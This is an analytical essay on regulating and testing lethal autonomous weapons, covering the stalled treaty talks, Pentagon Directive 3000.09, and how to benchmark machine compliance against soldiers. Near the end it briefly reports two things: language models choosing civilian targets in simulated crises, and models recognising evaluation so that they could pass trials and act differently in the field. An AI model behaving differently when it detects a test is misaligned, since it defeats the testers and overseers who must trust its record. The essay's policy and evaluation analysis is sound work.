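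Supporters of a ban answer that if these weapons cannot apply distinction and proportionality, and leave nobody to blame, no code of practice will make them acceptable. A treaty would also set one rule for every country that joined, whereas under soft law each military could judge its own machines. Best practice also develops only through experience. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

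Lucas's point about disaster relief is weak, because a treaty can forbid machines to select and attack targets and still allow rescue robots. His point about enforcement is stronger. Governments have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting that no inspector can see.

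But a government that would break a treaty is unlikely to follow a voluntary code. Lucas's precepts also depend on binding law more than he admits, because compulsory seminars, compensation and prison sentences all need a legislature to enact them and courts to apply them.

### The talks and the American rules in late 2026

Governments have discussed a treaty in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the latest conference, which ended on November 21, 2026, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the accord's rules could be binding or optional.

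The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

Lucas wrote in 2013 that proposals for a ban did not reflect the concerns of most of those affected. That is hard to defend as a claim about governments now, since the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But he was right that some of the countries that matter most would not accept them.

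The same countries that resisted a treaty have also weakened non-binding commitments. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarized a *Washington Post* investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards from a non-binding draft at an earlier round in September. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review targets picked by AI before a strike. Reliability and human oversight are central to Lucas's precepts.

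Directive 3000.09 is the closest American equivalent to Lucas's soft law, since it binds the Pentagon but is not a statute. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public version and replaced one from November 2012. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This supplies the design requirement missing from Lucas's due-care rule. But the phrase is about as vague as his "human oversight", and the Pentagon does not interpret it as requiring a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, including the problem of accountability.

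The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in force when Lucas published his precepts, did not prohibit robots from being both autonomous and lethal. Autonomous weapons that used only non-lethal means against equipment, such as jammers, could go ahead without special approval. So could some lethal defensive systems under human supervision. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use. When the revised version came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system either.

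The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The government had published no new version by late September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon is in a hurry and wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Engineers have little certainty about what they must answer for if one administration can rewrite the directive in three months.

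A statute would be harder to change than the directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to step in or shut autonomous weapons down, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators at the imaginary checkpoint would need such records to tell an honest mistake from a concealed fault. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

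## Can a machine's compliance be compared with a soldier's?

Records of how a weapon chose its targets help investigators after a wrongful strike, but the Arkin test requires evidence before anyone uses the weapon. Lucas's Precept 10 requires officials to set numerical benchmarks for human performance "under the conditions of anticipated use" before testing begins. The machine must then meet or exceed them. If the benchmarks were set afterward, a manufacturer could choose soldiers who did worse than its robot for the comparison.

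For a checkpoint, the benchmark would be the number of wrongful shots divided by the number of times a soldier had to decide whether to fire. Armies investigate some wrongful shootings, so they know part of the first number. They usually lack the second, because a soldier who looks at a car and lets it through has no reason to write a report.

### What the figures on soldiers measure

Arkin bases his low opinion of soldiers on a survey by a US Army mental health team, which anonymously questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the team was looking at ethical behavior for the first time, so that the military could improve its training.

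In the survey results that Arkin lists, only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third of the troops would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17% thought they should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. But these figures measure attitudes, and a marine who despises civilians may still hold his fire because his sergeant is watching.

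A few answers did concern conduct. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, and just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done. The first figure includes needless property damage, hitting and kicking, but not shooting. It also counts people instead of decisions, so a soldier who kicked one man during his tour counts the same as one who kicked someone every week.

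In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official says that troops who had hostile thoughts did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the tenth of survey respondents who admitted abuse or damage, a result that the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported in its first sentence. The survey supports Arkin's view that misconduct was common, but it does not provide an error rate that a robot would have to improve on.

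People still use the survey as if it measured compliance. One question was whether they would turn in a comrade for wounding or killing an innocent noncombatant, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say they would. Some of them may have been unsure. *Warfare* (2026) describes the same percentages as troops who "would not report" the comrade, and misprints the victim as an "innocent combatant".

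Human performance also varies with the circumstances. Angry soldiers in the survey were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, compared with a third in moderate combat and 8% in light combat. Several men can witness the same murder, so these percentages don't measure the number of murders, but they suggest that a benchmark from a quiet sector wouldn't be valid for a violent one. Training may change the benchmark too. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) gave Congress strategies for better instruction in battlefield ethics. If those strategies worked, a robot that matched the troops of 2006 might have fallen short of later troops.

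Data on mistaken identity come closer to what Precept 10 requires. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, report that friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed. Because these figures are shares of total losses, they depend on how many losses the enemy inflicted. If the Iraqis had destroyed 500 American vehicles, the 27 lost to friendly fire would have made up about 5% of the total.

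Trabucco and Heller also write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war, citing a 2018 report by the analyst Larry Lewis. The figure presumably covers only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since insurgents who bomb a market kill civilians deliberately. It shows that misidentification was a large part of the problem, but it isn't an error rate per decision either.

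### One task at a time

Trabucco and Heller found that nobody had systematically compared soldiers with autonomous weapons, even though both sides of the debate thought the comparison decisive. They proposed a research program in six steps. For each principle of the law of armed conflict, researchers would list the mental tasks a fighter must complete to comply. They would measure how well machines do those tasks and project how much they will improve, then measure how well soldiers do them and work out whether training could help. Finally, they would map the situations in which each complies better.

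One of their two examples is a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, an attacker must tell a vehicle from a gun emplacement, a truck from a tank, a civilian truck from a military one, and building supplies from ammunition. A machine might do well at the first three tasks and badly at the fourth, and a single score for "distinction" would not show the difference.

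The other example happened in Afghanistan, where women were cutting grass with metal sickles in a place the enemy had attacked before. American soldiers took the group for men because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and they mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

Trabucco and Heller think a machine might have avoided some of these errors. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, and a machine should not have that problem. They add that a machine won't mistake people for enemies merely because it expects to find enemies. This claim is less certain, because software trained mostly on pictures of fighters can learn much the same bias.

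They also point to a security system that identifies weapons carried through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. Weapons are much easier to identify at a doorway than on a battlefield, and even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and that 100 of the 10,000 people in a market carry guns. It will flag 95 armed people and 495 unarmed ones, so more than four in five of the people it flags will have no gun.

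One proposed remedy for difficult cases is to let a machine attack only targets that are lawful beyond question. That would prevent many wrongful attacks, but it would also leave soldiers with all the doubtful cases and make their record look worse by comparison. A fair benchmark therefore has to give both sides the same cases. It also has to count the lawful targets they miss as well as the unlawful ones they hit, because otherwise a robot that never fired would have a perfect record.

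*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects the direct comparison of machines with people. How often a rifle jams depends on the sand and on whether the marine carrying it cleans it, and an autonomous weapon's reliability depends on its crew in the same way. The article recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. Precept 10 could easily accommodate this by having testers compare a checkpoint crew that has a robot with one that doesn't. But the testers would have to use ordinary crews, because a robot that performs well with the manufacturer's engineers beside it may do worse with tired conscripts.

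### Which soldier sets the benchmark

Lucas once suggested a newly recruited private as the standard, but his written precepts mention only "human agents". Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, describes three possible standards. The lowest is how soldiers actually behave in war, including the careless ones. A stricter standard is how soldiers perform when they make every reasonable effort to obey the law. The strictest is near-perfect accuracy, which he thinks people might demand because machines' abilities have no obvious upper limit.

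The Arkin test uses the lowest of these standards. Sparrow does not choose among them. He thinks people who judge rules of war by their results should accept the lowest, since a machine that meets it does no more harm than the soldiers it replaces. He thinks those who believe a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should insist on at least reasonable effort.

That standard is also the hardest to measure. An army can stage an exercise and count its soldiers' mistakes, but soldiers are likely to be more careful than in battle when they know that examiners are watching and nobody will shoot back. The exercise would measure something closer to reasonable effort. To learn how soldiers behave in war, the army would need records of decisions under fire, including all the decisions not to shoot.

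Sparrow uses the standards to discuss surrender, which Lucas told him was one of the first problems American military ethicists raised when discussing autonomous weapons. The law forbids attacking anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A robot that can recognize an enemy soldier must also notice that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and put up his hands. The signals differ between countries and types of unit. Some are false, and Sparrow notes that soldiers may legitimately attack people who seem to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking.

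Trabucco and Heller think machines will be able to recognize surrender, because the law protects people who give a clear sign, such as a white flag or raised hands, and a robot only has to detect that sign. The law's use of the word "clearly" supports them. A robot would not have to judge anyone's intentions if it spared everyone who gave the signal, including people who were faking.

Such a robot would be less useful militarily. Sparrow expects that enemy troops would surrender whenever it appeared and start fighting again when it left. He thinks they would even be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no soldiers were near enough to take them prisoner. Commanders would then want a robot that accepted surrenders less readily, and it would have to judge intentions after all.

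Sparrow guessed in 2015 that reliable recognition of surrender might be decades away, which is weak evidence about software today. Soldiers' compliance is no easier to measure now than it was then, because when soldiers shoot a man who is trying to surrender, they may be the only surviving witnesses.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an army did obtain a benchmark, and that soldiers fire wrongly in 1 of every 1,000 decisions (an invented figure, like the others in this example). Testers want to be 95% confident that the robot is no worse. If its true error rate were also 1 in 1,000, the chance of its getting through n independent trials without an error would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers need that chance to be 5% or less:

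0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

They therefore need about 3,000 trials with no errors at all. If the robot makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

This test would often reject good robots. A robot exactly as reliable as the soldiers has only a 5% chance of passing the 3,000 trials. One that makes half as many errors passes about 22% of the time, and even one that makes a tenth as many fails about one time in four. Running more trials and allowing a few errors would reject fewer good robots but would cost more.

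The trials must also resemble the robot's real work. If testers ran the same dozen scenes 250 times each, they would have 3,000 results but would learn little about how the robot would behave in a thirteenth scene. If the manufacturer changes the recognition software, the old results may no longer apply.

An average can also hide where a machine is dangerous. In the next example, which also uses invented figures, nine in ten decisions take place in open country.

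| Wrongful attacks, as a share of decisions | Soldiers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Open country (90% of decisions) | 2% | 1% |
| Towns (10% of decisions) | 10% | 14% |
| Overall | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The machine's overall rate is 2.3% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14), compared with 2.8% for the soldiers (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10). But an army that sent the machine into towns would wrongly kill more people there than it did with soldiers. If more than a fifth of the decisions were in towns, the machine would also do worse overall. The best policy is to use the machine in open country and soldiers in towns, which lowers the rate to 1.9%.

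Precept 10 allows for this, because an army could set a benchmark for each kind of setting. Each additional setting requires more testing, though. A town at night with civilians fleeing, for example, would need its own benchmark and trials.

Driverless cars show how much data a good comparison takes. Waymo, which runs robot taxis in American cities, has published comparisons covering many millions of driverless miles, in which its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These comparisons were possible because people drive the same streets every day, and police and insurers record many of their crashes. Armies have no comparable body of everyday data on soldiers. An enemy may also study an autonomous weapon's software for ways to trick it into attacking the wrong people, a problem Waymo's taxis don't face from other drivers.

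### Tests that leave out the soldiers

DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts under ASIMOV, a program that attempts to measure how well autonomous weapons comply with law and ethics. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said its manager, T. J. Klausutis. The program has two phases and lasts 24 months (Keller, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*).

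Arkin is working on this problem too, with DARPA funding and co-authors from Lockheed Martin, one of the seven contractors. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes "readiness levels" that combine three scores. Evaluators rate the ethical difficulty of a mission and use the weapon's design and test records to rate its capability. For the third score, they simulate many variants of the mission and rate what the weapon does. In one mission, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, an apartment building on another and a lone taxi nearby.

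The result is a number, sometimes followed by a letter, for each of five principles such as reliability. Zero means the proposed use is illegal. One means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum.

The letters cover ethics beyond the law, including some of what Lucas left out. An A is for deliberately reducing civilian harm more than the law requires, and a B is for honor. A C concerns whether the war itself is just, and a D is for help with difficult choices, such as whether to fire on an armed child whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. Lucas could probably accept the A, since testers can count simulated casualties. The C is stranger, because it is hard to see what a drone could contribute to that question or why an army would want it to.

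The lawyer's minimum also differs from the comparison with human soldiers that gave the Arkin test its name. A robot could meet the minimum and still make more mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, or miss it and make fewer. Arkin and colleagues describe a method but give no results, so they do not show which is more likely.

Kitware, a software company, won a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024). Its staff also helped write *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark that puts a simulated drone through military missions. The team had the drone search for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 settings. It classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy settings, and the team concluded that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely.

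The drone ran a simple search program, so the result is weak evidence of how the best available systems would perform. But it shows that a machine can recognize civilians and still fail to take account of them, a failure that a test of recognition alone would not detect.

The score can also be misleading on its own. In one worked example, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. If it fails the easiest check, that check is left out and the score rises to 50, so a buyer who looked only at the score would choose a drone that failed a check over one that passed all three. A separate confidence figure does fall, from 100% to about 67%.

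Diller and colleagues did not have soldiers attempt the same missions, though this looks like the easiest way to begin the comparison Trabucco and Heller wanted. Operators could watch the same simulated video and mark targets under the same time limits. They would be calmer than soldiers in combat, but they would at least face the same cases as the machine.

Language models raise a further problem, because armies are considering them for planning attacks. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Those models are now out of date, and Drinkall compared them with one another, not with officers. His more lasting finding is that a measure of the civilian casualties the models would tolerate rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7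 late in it, so a short test would have made them look safer than they were.

Newer models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Some language models have shown signs of recognizing that they are under evaluation. A weapon controlled by such a model could pass every trial and then act differently in the field, even if no one falsified a result. To catch this, testers would have to keep comparing its conduct in trials with its field records.
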